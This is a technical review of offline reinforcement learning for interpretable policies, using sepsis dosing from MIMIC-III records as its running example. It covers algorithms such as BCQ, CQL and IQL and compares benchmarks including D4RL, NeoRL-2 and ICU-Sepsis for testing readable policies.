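# Making reinforcement learning from real-world data interpretable: algorithms, benchmarks and the limits set by noisy, partial records

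## What offline reinforcement learning is and what it means to explain a policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, then the situation changes and the cycle repeats. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. Ordinarily the program learns by trial and error, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as one example. No hospital would let a partly trained program treat patients, but hospitals do have treatment histories in which physicians chose the actions.

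The learned rule, or policy, is usually a neural network, which outputs a dose without an explanation that a physician could check. Researchers can either learn a policy that a person can understand, or keep the network and explain it afterwards.

### The sepsis task

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Clinicians treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They have no universally agreed way to set the doses of fluids and vasopressors for a given patient. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) traces the now familiar version of this problem to a 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues, who used records from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of intensive-care stays.

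The standard formalism is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

In the sepsis task, the state is a list of 48 numbers. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, assembled it for 17,898 patients from laboratory values, vital signs, fluid output and background facts such as age. Their records run from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. They averaged or summed the data in each 4-hour window, so a full record has 18 steps. An action combines the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given in one window. For each drug, bin 0 means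 none and bins 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the non-zero doses that physicians gave, so there are 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the end of the record, then +100 if the patient survives and -100 if the patient dies. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, attribute this scheme to the 2018 study.

A trajectory is one patient's stay recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, survival at the end of an 18-step record gives a return of about 84 from the first step. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is +100 or -100.

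A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, is the physicians' decision pattern, and the target policy is the new rule to be evaluated or used. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, and the difference $Q - V$ is the action's advantage. Because the sepsis reward has only two outcomes, a value of $V$ without discounting corresponds to a survival probability of $(V+100)/200$. In the cohort of Raghu and colleagues, 15,583 patients survived and 2,315 died in hospital, so the clinicians' average return on this scale is about 74.

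Other researchers have set up the task differently. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) uses the same 25 actions but records deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) uses hourly steps and a final reward of ±10. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds oxygen as a third treatment, lets doses vary continuously and derives the reward from the SOFA score, a clinical measure of organ failure. Returns from these versions are not comparable, even though all use data from MIMIC-III.

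The reward matters most here, since it determines what counts as a good policy. Raghu and colleagues used a final reward of ±15 and added small intermediate rewards for falling SOFA scores and lactate levels (lactate rises when tissue is short of oxygen). Intermediate rewards make learning easier, because a single reward after 18 steps gives little information about which dose mattered, but they can also change which policy is best. The form guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, and Riachi and colleagues point out that the sepsis rewards do not have this form.

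### Actions that the records rarely contain

Q-learning, from which most offline methods descend, rests on a simple identity. The best achievable value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. For every recorded step the learner therefore moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and at the end it recommends the action with the highest Q-value.

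The maximum causes a problem because it ranges over all 25 actions, including doses that no physician gave to a patient in a state like $s'$. The network extrapolates its estimates for those doses from other patients, and some are too high. The maximum favors these overestimates, and the update then copies them into the values of earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. A program that could act would try the overrated action, get a poor result and revise the estimate, but an offline program cannot test the action, so the error goes uncorrected.

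They showed the effect with a standard algorithm on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In three data settings, the offline learner did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, even when the two trained on identical data at the same time. When trained on a million steps of expert behaviour, the offline learner soon began taking non-expert actions, and its value estimates diverged.

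In medical records, thin coverage can do harm without any such visible breakdown. Raghu and colleagues found that their policy differed from the physicians' for the sickest patients, and attributed this to the small number of such cases. Riachi and colleagues describe another explanation, from Gottesman and co-authors. Physicians treat severe sepsis aggressively, and the reward function penalised high SOFA scores, so aggressive treatment was always paired with poor rewards in the data. The data included no severely ill patients who went untreated, whose outcomes might have been worse. The resulting policy recommended milder treatment for the sickest patients.

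A learned policy can also reach states that the records don't cover. Levine and colleagues reproduce a bound for a learner that imitates correct decisions with error rate $\epsilon$ on the recorded states. Over $H$ steps, its expected number of mistakes can grow with $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it makes more. If the learner can collect new data from the states it reaches, labelled with the correct decisions, the number grows only with $H\epsilon$. For an 18-step sepsis record, the factors multiplying $\epsilon$ are 324 and 18.

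Offline algorithms differ mainly in how they handle the unsupported actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) excludes them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) adapts BCQ to tasks with a short list of actions. A model $G(a|s)$ estimates how often the behaviour policy takes each action, and BCQ maximises only over actions whose estimated frequency, divided by that of the most common action, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and physicians choose their most common dose pair 40% of the time in some state, BCQ excludes any pair with a frequency of 12% or less. The method becomes ordinary Q-learning at a threshold of 0 and imitation at a threshold of 1. On Atari games, with data from one partly trained player, BCQ matched or beat a version of that player without its random moves.

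Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available and lowers the values of the doubtful ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error, which in one variant is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The first term smoothly approximates the highest Q-value in the state, which the penalty pushes down. The second term raises the values of actions that physicians took. With a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is provably, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, not each Q-value separately, so showing a physician the Q-values of individual doses as an explanation requires caution.

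Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates actions missing from the data during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits $V(s)$ to the Q-values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error, $|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2$, where $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average of these Q-values, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the highest of them. If two actions occur equally often in a state and have Q-values of 40 and 80, then $V$ is 60 at $\tau = 0.5$, 68 at 0.7 and 76 at 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\tau$ as a control on optimism within the data, with 0.7 as a compromise between using the best observed actions and avoiding being misled by noise. The Q-function is then fitted to the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages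 over chance outcomes, so that one patient's lucky recovery is not mistaken for the effect of a good dose.

IQL learns values but not a policy, so Kostrikov and colleagues derive the policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which amounts to selective imitation. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), the learner fits the policy to recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning and weights each pair by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ a constant. With $\beta = 20$, an action with an advantage of +20 counts about seven times as much as one with -20. The original algorithm alternates this step with collecting new data, which the offline version omits. A decision tree can be trained on weighted examples just as well as a neural network can, so AWR is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt to readable policies.

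Staying near the recorded actions also helps when evaluating the policy, because it keeps the importance weights moderate. These weights are the ratios of a trajectory's probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. But staying near the recorded actions also limits how good the policy can be. If the records contain no good treatment for some kind of patient, no offline algorithm can be expected to find one.

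### When the observation is not the state

The 48 numbers are only a partial record of the patient's true condition, though the definitions so far treat them as the condition itself. Partial observability means that the available observation does not determine the true state. To express it, Levine and colleagues add a set of observations and an observation function to the Markov decision process. The observation function, which they call the emission function, is $E(o_t|s_t)$, the probability of each observation given the hidden state. A policy can then depend only on the recorded observations, either the latest one, $\pi(a_t|o_t)$, or the whole history, $\pi(a_t|o_{0:t})$.

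The belief state is the probability of each possible true state given everything observed and done so far, $b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid o_{0:t}, a_{0:t-1})$. After an action $a_t$ and a new observation, Bayes' rule updates it:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; E(o_{t+1}|s')\sum_s T(s'|s,a_t)\,b_t(s).$$

Suppose an infection is equally likely to be controlled or uncontrolled before the next blood test. If 60% of uncontrolled cases and 20% of controlled ones produce a high lactate reading, then a high reading raises the probability that the infection is uncontrolled from 50% to 75%.

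In principle, a policy that uses only the belief state can perform as well as one that uses the full history. However, computing the belief state requires $T$ and $E$, and a hospital database contains neither. Practitioners instead use a history summary, a fixed set of features that stands in for everything recorded so far in the trajectory. No summary can recover an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded factor that affected both the treatment and its outcome.

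Partial observability can make it harder to keep a policy readable. A rule that uses only current blood pressure recommends the same treatment for two patients with the same reading, even if one has been recovering for a day and the other getting worse. Adding history can fix this, but it gives a person more features to follow.

### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

A policy is interpretable if a person can follow how it reaches an action from its own form, such as a small tree or formula. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards for a policy that nobody can read. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction, treating interpretability as a property of the model and explanation as an operation performed on it using a proxy. The survey also repeats two earlier tests. A model is simulatable if a person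 can work through its calculation, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step makes sense by itself.

The following policy for the sepsis task has three decision nodes. Its thresholds are invented for illustration and have no medical standing.

```
Mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg?
├── yes: Lactate above 4 mmol/L?
│        ├── yes: fluid bin 3, vasopressor bin 3
│        └── no:  fluid bin 2, vasopressor bin 1
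└── no:  Lactate above 2 mmol/L?
         ├── yes: fluid bin 2, vasopressor bin 0
         └── no:  fluid bin 1, vasopressor bin 0
```

A patient with a mean pressure of 58 and a lactate of 3.1 gets fluid bin 2 and vasopressor bin 1, and a nurse could check that without a computer. A reader can also see that the tree uses only two of the 48 features and four of the 25 actions, and that it ignores earlier doses. By comparison, the network of Raghu and colleagues has two hidden layers of 128 units, with about 22,500 weights leading into them. But nothing in even the small tree explains why it splits at 65 rather than 70. The tree shows how it reaches a dose, but the evidence that the dose is good is in the data and estimated values behind the tree.

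A decision tree can be too large to read. At a depth of ten it can have 1,024 leaves, and Glanois and colleagues note that a very deep tree may fail the simulatability test while a tiny network passes it. Researchers also use the word "interpretable" loosely. Raghu and colleagues called their network's policies "clinically interpretable" because histograms showed that the network, like the physicians, seldom prescribed vasopressors. Such histograms are a coarse post-hoc explanation, since they show how often each dose comes up but not which patient features led to it.

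Distillation, which means training a simple model to imitate a complex one, can produce either an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation. If the hospital doses patients by the distilled tree, the tree is the policy, but if the network still chooses the doses, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. Its value then depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the network computes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups both uses under interpretable policies, although the difference between them matters more than the shared label to anyone who has to act on the output. The survey lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one.

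### Three open questions about interpretable policies

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one that is constrained, in ways specific to its field, to be easier for people to understand. Reinforcement learning is the last of the ten challenges they list, and they pose three questions about it.

Constraints that might produce an accurate, interpretable policy include a fixed form such as a tree or rule list, a limit on size, and monotonicity, such as requiring that the fluid dose never fall as lactate rises. In supervised learning, one can minimise prediction error plus a penalty for complexity and tune the balance between them. Offline reinforcement learning has no comparable prediction error to minimise, so one has to estimate the policy's return instead.

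It can be unclear whether an interpretable policy exists that is as accurate as the black box. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2018 method by Verma and co-authors that writes policies as short programs, which perform slightly worse than the networks they imitate. Either the imitation lost something or no good short program existed, and nobody had a test to tell which. In supervised learning, a rough test is to train many different kinds of model. If all of them score about the same, a simple model of similar accuracy probably exists. Applying this test to logged data requires care, because noisy estimates of return can make unequal policies look equal.

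One question in explaining a policy is whether its state space can be simplified or interpreted. A 2021 study by Zhang and co-authors computed a policy only at the points where clinicians treat patients differently, rather than at every time step, which made the state space much smaller and planning faster. Partial observability makes such simplification harder, because a feature that looks dispensable may contain information about what happened earlier.

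### The case for each approach

Rudin and colleagues argue for interpretable models mainly on the grounds that explanations of black boxes are often wrong or incomplete. They describe COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it, found race to be important in the approximation, and concluded, mistakenly on this account, that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. A surrogate can predict well while relying on different variables from the original model, so a surrogate tree could mislead a physician in the same way. Rudin and colleagues also deny that readable models are generally less accurate. On tabular data, where each column is meaningful on its own, most algorithms predict about equally well, and a readable model helps its makers find faults in the data. The sepsis state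 is tabular in this sense. But the evidence comes from single predictions, while a policy has to perform well over a sequence of decisions in which small errors compound.

One argument for post-hoc explanation is that the same survey identified no general, well-performing interpretable method for deep reinforcement learning. Saulières counts many proposals, but their number is not evidence that they perform well. Networks have the advantage on raw input such as a robot's camera images, where a tree over single pixels would explain nothing. Explaining a network after training also leaves its return unchanged and lets a team use BCQ, CQL or IQL as published. Sometimes a narrow answer is enough, such as which change in a patient's values would have changed the dose.

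For sepsis, it is better on balance to try a readable policy first, because the inputs are 48 named quantities, the actions are few, and a wrong explanation could lead to a patient's death. For a robot that steers by camera, a post-hoc explanation may be the only kind available. Rudin has proposed a stricter rule for high-stakes decisions, which would forbid a black box unless its deployer proves that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. In the offline setting, that proof would require comparing policies that nobody has run.

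## Choosing a dataset or benchmark to adapt

To find out whether a readable policy can match a neural network, researchers need a task on which they can score both. A benchmark provides a dataset, a reward and an agreed way to measure a policy's return. Most offline reinforcement learning benchmarks were designed to rank algorithms, by people who didn't expect anyone to read the policies, and some suit readable ones much better than others.

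The main choice is between simulators and real records. In a simulator, anyone can run a new policy as often as necessary and measure its return. Hospital charts don't allow this, because the new policy will sometimes pick a dose that the patient never received, and nobody knows what that dose would have done. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) decided against using real records for their benchmark, *D4RL*, because running every candidate policy on a real system would be hard to standardise and they judged off-policy evaluation too unreliable. They cite the Criteo challenge, a 2017 contest on placing advertisements. Its dataset was unusually large, but the estimates varied so much that the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline.

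Simulated data have the opposite weakness of being too tidy. No laboratory results are missing by accident, and usually only the variables the programmer included affect the outcome. A policy can therefore do well in a simulator and still fail on records with gaps and hidden causes.

### What to ask of a benchmark

A rule such as "lactate above 4 mmol/L" is readable only because lactate is a named quantity with a known unit. If the column were labelled obs_7 and rescaled to an average of zero, the decision tree would be just as short, but no physician could check it. The public file for a nuclear fusion task, *neorl2-dataset*, has columns labelled obs_0 and obs_1, and describes the first only as "Observation state dimension 0". A researcher may be able to recover the real names from the simulator's code.

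Benchmarks also differ in whether researchers can run a new policy or only estimate its return. The most useful ones allow both. If the logs include the behaviour policy's probability of taking each logged action, a researcher can estimate a new policy's return from the logs, then run the policy to measure the estimate's error.

It also matters whether a trained agent or a person produced the data. A trained agent responds only to the observations it receives, so if the log contains all of them, it has no unmeasured confounders. A physician also responds to things that are not recorded in the chart, such as how a patient looks. Data from people are harder to learn from, but only they can be used to check whether an explanation makes sense beside ordinary practice. Fu and colleagues point out that a partly trained network belongs to the same class of models as the learner, while a person's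 behaviour may not fit that class. This mismatch biases any method that has to estimate action probabilities.

It helps if a dataset or benchmark hides or delays some information, since this is very common in real records. Ideally, the researcher knows how much is hidden or delayed and can vary the amount. If a readable policy fails, the researcher can then test whether the missing information caused the failure.

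Finally, it helps to know whether any small policy performs well on the task. Otherwise, a poor score for a tree is as ambiguous as the results of the short programs by Verma and co-authors. A published short policy with a known score would resolve this ambiguity, as would a simulator small enough to compute the best possible return.

### D4RL

Most papers on offline methods use the D4RL benchmark. Each task has a dataset, typically of a million steps, and a simulator for scoring. The best-known tasks use three simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. To make the "medium" dataset for each robot, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of its behaviour. The "medium-replay" dataset contains everything recorded during training up to that point, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data in equal parts.

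Other tasks have less uniform data. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, and the data come from a planner that sets waypoints for a trained walking policy. In Adroit, a simulated hand hammers a nail or opens a door, and one dataset per task consists of 25 human demonstrations. D4RL also includes simulated traffic control and driving. Fu and colleagues left out recommendation because the available simulators relied on stylised models of users that researchers had not thoroughly evaluated.

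Scores are normalised as

$$100\times\frac{\text{average return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy}-\text{return of a random policy}}.$$

*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of -280.18 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, so a score of 46.7 means a return of about 5,500. The scale compares a learner with an expert, not with the policy that collected the data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) tests one method on both D4RL robot tasks and sepsis care. On the medium-replay data it uses, a learner could beat every policy that collected the data and still score well below 100.

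*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported the highest recent average over the nine usual robot datasets, 90.91, in October 2026. In January, *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had reported an average of 89.2 (802.7 in total). Both papers are preprints, and each evaluates its own method. IQL, a method from 2021, averages 77.0 in the January paper's table. Hopper alone accounts for more than half of the October method's gain over IQL, and the October method scores slightly lower than IQL on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. On AntMaze, where the score is the percentage of attempts that reach the goal, the best method in the January table averages 75 over six datasets.

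These numbers are less useful for explained policies than they look. The method of Lu and colleagues compresses ten steps of behaviour into a code, shifts the code towards those of better trajectories, and decodes it into ten actions, so a person would find it very hard to follow any single decision. The robots' observations have physical meanings, but few readers could say whether a given torque at the knee is sensible, so even a tree for controlling Hopper that is short enough to print may give them no way to spot a mistake.

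The maze data are also hard to imitate with a tree, because the planner stores the waypoint it is heading for and the observation doesn't include it. The same position can therefore appear in the log with different actions. This is an advantage for research on history summaries, because the hidden variable is known and can be added back to the observation.

### NeoRL and the realworldrl-suite

D4RL's data are more plentiful and varied than real plants and hospitals can usually offer. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) designed *NeoRL* to narrow this gap. Besides the three robots, it includes a simulator of industrial control inspired by equipment such as gas turbines, a stock-trading task with 30 stocks, and CityLearn, in which the policy manages hot and chilled water storage in buildings to reshape electricity demand. For each task, they trained an agent to convergence and kept earlier versions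 that earned about 25%, 50% and 75% of its return. These versions generated the low, medium and high datasets, each available with 99, 999 or 9,999 trajectories (at most 999 for trading). A separate policy of similar quality generated test data a tenth as large.

Qin and colleagues also compared each learned policy with the noise-free version of the behaviour policy, which is what a plant would be running. When collecting data, they added noise to the actions 20% of the time on most tasks. This lowers the return in the log, so a learner can beat the log simply by imitating it without the noise. Many algorithms failed to beat the noise-free policy by much. In a later conference paper, Qin, Zhang and colleagues call the older practice of comparing with the noisy log a "degraded baseline". A benchmark for readable policies should keep the stricter, noise-free comparison, since the existing controller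 is often readable already.

The industrial and building tasks look more promising than the robot tasks, because an engineer would recognise the quantities involved. The original industrial simulator shows the learner only part of the system's state, but Qin and colleagues supplied all of it. That choice needs reversing, because restoring the restriction would give a partially observable task for which the true state is available.

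Later researchers have mostly used the robot tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) tests only the three robot tasks, with 1,000 trajectories each, and says it follows previous studies in doing so. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares 13 methods on the same tasks. Its best HalfCheetah scores in December 2025 were 58.5 on the low-quality data and 81.1 on the medium-quality data, compared with 38.2 and 54.6 for CQL. Anyone who adapts the industrial tasks will have fewer recent results to compare with.

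The realworldrl-suite, which Google researchers released in 2020, takes simple simulated control problems and adds practical difficulties, such as delays, sensor noise and safety limits, at strengths the user can set. One problem, balancing a pole on a cart, has only a few named variables, and control engineers have long had short formulas for it. Fu and colleagues note that RL Unplugged, a rival collection of offline datasets, includes tasks from this suite, again with data from partly trained agents. The suite works well for controlled experiments on noise and gaps, but nobody's health or money depends on its simulated tasks, so it can't show whether a practitioner would find an explanation useful.

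### NeoRL-2

After applying offline learning in industry, the NeoRL group concluded that their benchmark had left out some common difficulties. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) built seven new simulated tasks around those difficulties. They say they could not use real business data, partly for privacy and partly because nobody could evaluate new policies on the real systems. The simulators are deliberately simple, designed to reproduce the difficulties rather than the systems in detail.

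Most tasks have 100,000 training steps and 20,000 validation steps. Fusion, the control of a tokamak reactor, has only 2,000 training steps, or 20 runs of 100 steps each. In the table below, the input counts come from *neorl2 dataset*, a mirror of the project's code page, and the difficulties come from a summary by Polixir, the company that maintains the benchmark. The scores come from Gao and colleagues (2025) and Han and colleagues (2026) and use the same kind of scale as D4RL.

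| Task | Inputs | Main difficulty | Score of the data | Best learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline (water flow) | 52 | Delay | 69.3 | 95.2 (2026) |
| Simglucose (diabetes) | 31 | Delay, outside influences | 73.9 | 94.9 (2026) |
| RocketRecovery (landing) | 7 | Wind, little data | 75.3 | 84.6 (2026) |
| RandomFrictionHopper | 13 | Varying friction | 28.7 | 35.1 (2025) |
| DMSD (two masses on springs) | 6 | Data from a fixed controller | 56.6 | 78.7 (2025) |
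| Fusion | 15 | Very little data | 48.8 | 61.8 (2026) |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 18 | Safety limit, little data | 73.6 | 71.2 (2025) |

Gao and colleagues count a task as solved at a score of 95, and none of their nine baseline methods solved any of the tasks. The 2026 results are from Han and colleagues' method, ACPO, which adjusts during training how closely the policy must keep to the recorded actions. It beats the data on six of the seven tasks and just passes 95 on Pipeline. But each figure is an average over only three training runs. On RocketRecovery, the gain over the data is 9.3 points and the standard deviation is 10.2, so that improvement could be due to chance.

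Simglucose is the most instructive for medicine. It simulates the blood sugar of a person with diabetes over a day, with meals at random times and drugs that take effect slowly. Plain imitation scored 75.1, about the same as the data, while CQL scored 11.0 and several other methods did no better. Using a conservative algorithm therefore does not by itself prevent a bad policy, and a tree distilled from the CQL policy would be easy to read but would still lead to bad treatment.

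DMSD comes closest to having a known small policy. Its data come from a PID controller, a standard device in industry that computes its output from the current error $e_t$ (the distance from the target), the accumulated error and the latest change:

$$u_t = K_P\,e_t + K_I\sum_{k\le t} e_k + K_D\,(e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

Gao and colleagues searched for good values of the three constants, ranked the resulting controllers and picked one from near the middle to collect the data. That controller scores 56.6, and the search evidently found better ones. Publishing the best would provide a fair baseline for every readable policy. The task has only six inputs, and the formula shows why history matters, since two of its three terms depend on earlier errors.

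Pipeline may have a short solution too. Water takes a fixed time to travel through a 100-metre pipe, and the target flow at the outlet has only a 0.3% chance of changing at each step. Setting the inlet flow to the current target should therefore work well except just after a change. This is a guess from the description, but anyone with the simulator could check it.

There are some problems to fix or work around. Gao and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which a hospital couldn't do, so their baseline scores are an optimistic guide to practice. All the behaviour policies are deterministic, meaning that they always take the same action in the same situation, so the data can't be used to test off-policy evaluation that relies on importance weights. For Fusion, the simulator is a neural network trained to copy a real reactor, so a score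 measures success on the copy. The paper and Polixir's code page also describe the data differently. According to the paper, the behaviour policies ranked between 20% and 75% among those saved in training, while according to the code page they earned 50% to 80% of the expert's return. The Hopper data's score of 28.7 fits poorly with the code page's description.

As with NeoRL, researchers don't always use the whole set. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) reports results only on RocketRecovery and SafetyHalfCheetah, leaving out both tasks with long delays.

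### Real robots

The TriFinger datasets are a partial exception to the trade-off between realism and exact scoring. They come from real three-fingered robots that push or lift a cube, and their makers let other researchers submit policies to run on the same machines. The sensor noise and wear are therefore real, and policies' scores are measured directly. However, trained agents produced the data, and explaining the position of each finger joint is no easier than explaining Hopper. The benchmark also depends on someone maintaining the robots.

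### Clinical records

For names and units, the MIMIC-III sepsis data are a better choice than any robot task. The full database covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients between 2001 and 2012. To get access, researchers must complete a course on data protection and sign an agreement. The data reflect real practice, which was shaped by reasons that the records don't show.

MIMIC-III has no single sepsis benchmark. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, note that small differences in how researchers query and clean the records have produced slightly different versions of the task. The reported returns are also only estimates, so naming a best current score would be meaningless. The 2026 benchmark that adds oxygen as a third treatment may help to standardise the task, but it can't show what would have happened under treatments that patients didn't receive. Without those outcomes,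 someone may already have found a good small policy in these data and be unable to prove that it is good.

Two other sources cover diseases that progress more slowly. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) follows volunteers over years with brain scans and memory tests, and the CorEvitas registry records visits and drug changes for people with arthritis. Their features have clear clinical meanings and each patient's history contains few decisions, which makes a readable policy more plausible than in intensive care. Neither comes with an agreed reward or a simulator, so they are better suited to describing what physicians usually do than to proving that a new policy is better.

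### Clinical simulators

ICU-Sepsis is designed to combine real records with exact scoring. Choudhary and colleagues took about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, kept the usual 4-hour steps and 25 dose pairs, and grouped similar observations into clusters. After removing problematic clusters and adding three states for the end of a stay, they had 716 states. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each possible next state and used the proportions as transition probabilities. The reward is +1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so a policy's return is its survival rate.

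Because the simulator is a table of probabilities, nobody needs to run simulated patients to score a policy. Let $P_\pi(s,s')$ be the probability of moving from one patient state to another under policy $\pi$, and $r_\pi(s)$ the probability of moving directly to survival. The values satisfy $V = r_\pi + P_\pi V$, so the survival rate is

$$J(\pi) = d_0^\top (I - P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi,$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. An ordinary computer solves this in well under a second. The best possible policy achieves 0.88, which makes the cost of readability measurable. If the best tree with eight leaves reached 0.85, its reader would give up three percentage points of simulated survival.

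However, the range of scores is narrow. The estimated clinician policy and a policy that picks actions at random both score 0.78. The random policy does this well because Choudhary and colleagues kept only actions that physicians had taken at least 20 times in a state, and the simulator responds to any other action with the average effect of the permitted ones. A score of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that a policy is competent, and all useful differences lie between 0.78 and 0.88. The best learned policies reached 0.86 in 2024, but each learned by trial and error on more than 200,000 simulated patients, so their scores do not show what an offline method could achieve.

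Because ICU-Sepsis replaces rare actions, the rules a decision tree prints may not describe the treatments that produced its score. A tree may print "fluid bin 4, vasopressor bin 0" for a group of patients and score well, although the simulator gave them a random mixture of other treatments. Anyone adapting ICU-Sepsis should forbid the replaced actions, or at least report how often a policy recommends them.

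A state in ICU-Sepsis is a number from 0 to 715, which has no clinical meaning by itself. Choudhary and colleagues supply the average of 47 clinical features for each cluster, so a decision tree can split on those averages once someone has converted them back to ordinary units. The simulator also has no partial observability, since the next state depends only on the current cluster and action. Real stays are evidently more complicated, averaging 13.3 steps in the data but only 9.2 in the simulator under the estimated clinician policy. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to draw conclusions about treatment. For example, a policy based only on the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can be dangerous.

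EpiCare and DTR-Bench, both from 2024, use simulated patients whose responses to treatment are specified by the designers rather than estimated from hospital records. In EpiCare, the disease state is hidden and the policy receives only symptoms, while DTR-Bench includes tasks on cancer, diabetes and sepsis. Because the designers know the hidden state, these benchmarks are useful for testing whether a summary of a patient's history captures what a policy needs. They are weaker evidence about medicine than ICU-Sepsis, whose probabilities come from patient data.

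### Ranking the candidates

The table below orders the candidates by how much work they need before they can support a fair test of explained policies, not by their value once adapted. MIMIC-III is near the bottom, yet any claim about treating sepsis must eventually be tested on real records. A sensible plan would be to develop a method on DMSD and ICU-Sepsis, where mistakes are easy to detect, and then apply it to MIMIC-III without expecting a precise score.

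| Rank | Candidate | Changes needed | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NeoRL-2: DMSD, Pipeline and Simglucose | Label the inputs; publish a short reference policy | Offline data and a simulator already exist, and DMSD has a known three-constant controller |
| 2 | ICU-Sepsis | Generate a fixed dataset; restore units; forbid replaced actions; hide some features | Scores are exact and the best return is known, but the task is fully observable and has no offline results |
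| 3 | realworldrl-suite | Fix one set of delays and noise levels; add short reference policies | Difficulties are adjustable, but the tasks have little practical meaning |
| 4 | EpiCare and DTR-Bench | Agree on datasets and readable features; compare with real practice | The hidden state is available for checking, but the patients are invented |
| 5 | NeoRL: industrial and building tasks | Label the inputs; restore hidden variables; rerun recent methods | The quantities suit engineers, but most recent papers use only the robots |
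| 6 | D4RL: robot tasks | Find good small policies; describe actions in terms people can judge | Many results exist for comparison, but readers can't easily check a rule about joint torques |
| 7 | TriFinger | Replace joint-level inputs with readable ones; secure access to the robots | Scores come from real machines, but running policies depends on special equipment |
| 8 | MIMIC-III sepsis records | Fix the patient selection, reward and estimation method; study hidden causes | Features and practice are real, but every score is an estimate |
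| 9 | ADNI and CorEvitas | Define the decisions and reward, then make all the changes listed for MIMIC-III | The features are readable, but the data lack an agreed task as well as a simulator |

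## Scoring a policy from logged data

Without a simulator, researchers have to score a new policy by off-policy evaluation, estimating its return from data that the behaviour policy produced. Several methods exist, and *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes their use across healthcare studies as largely inconsistent. Researchers should choose an evaluation method before they learn a policy.

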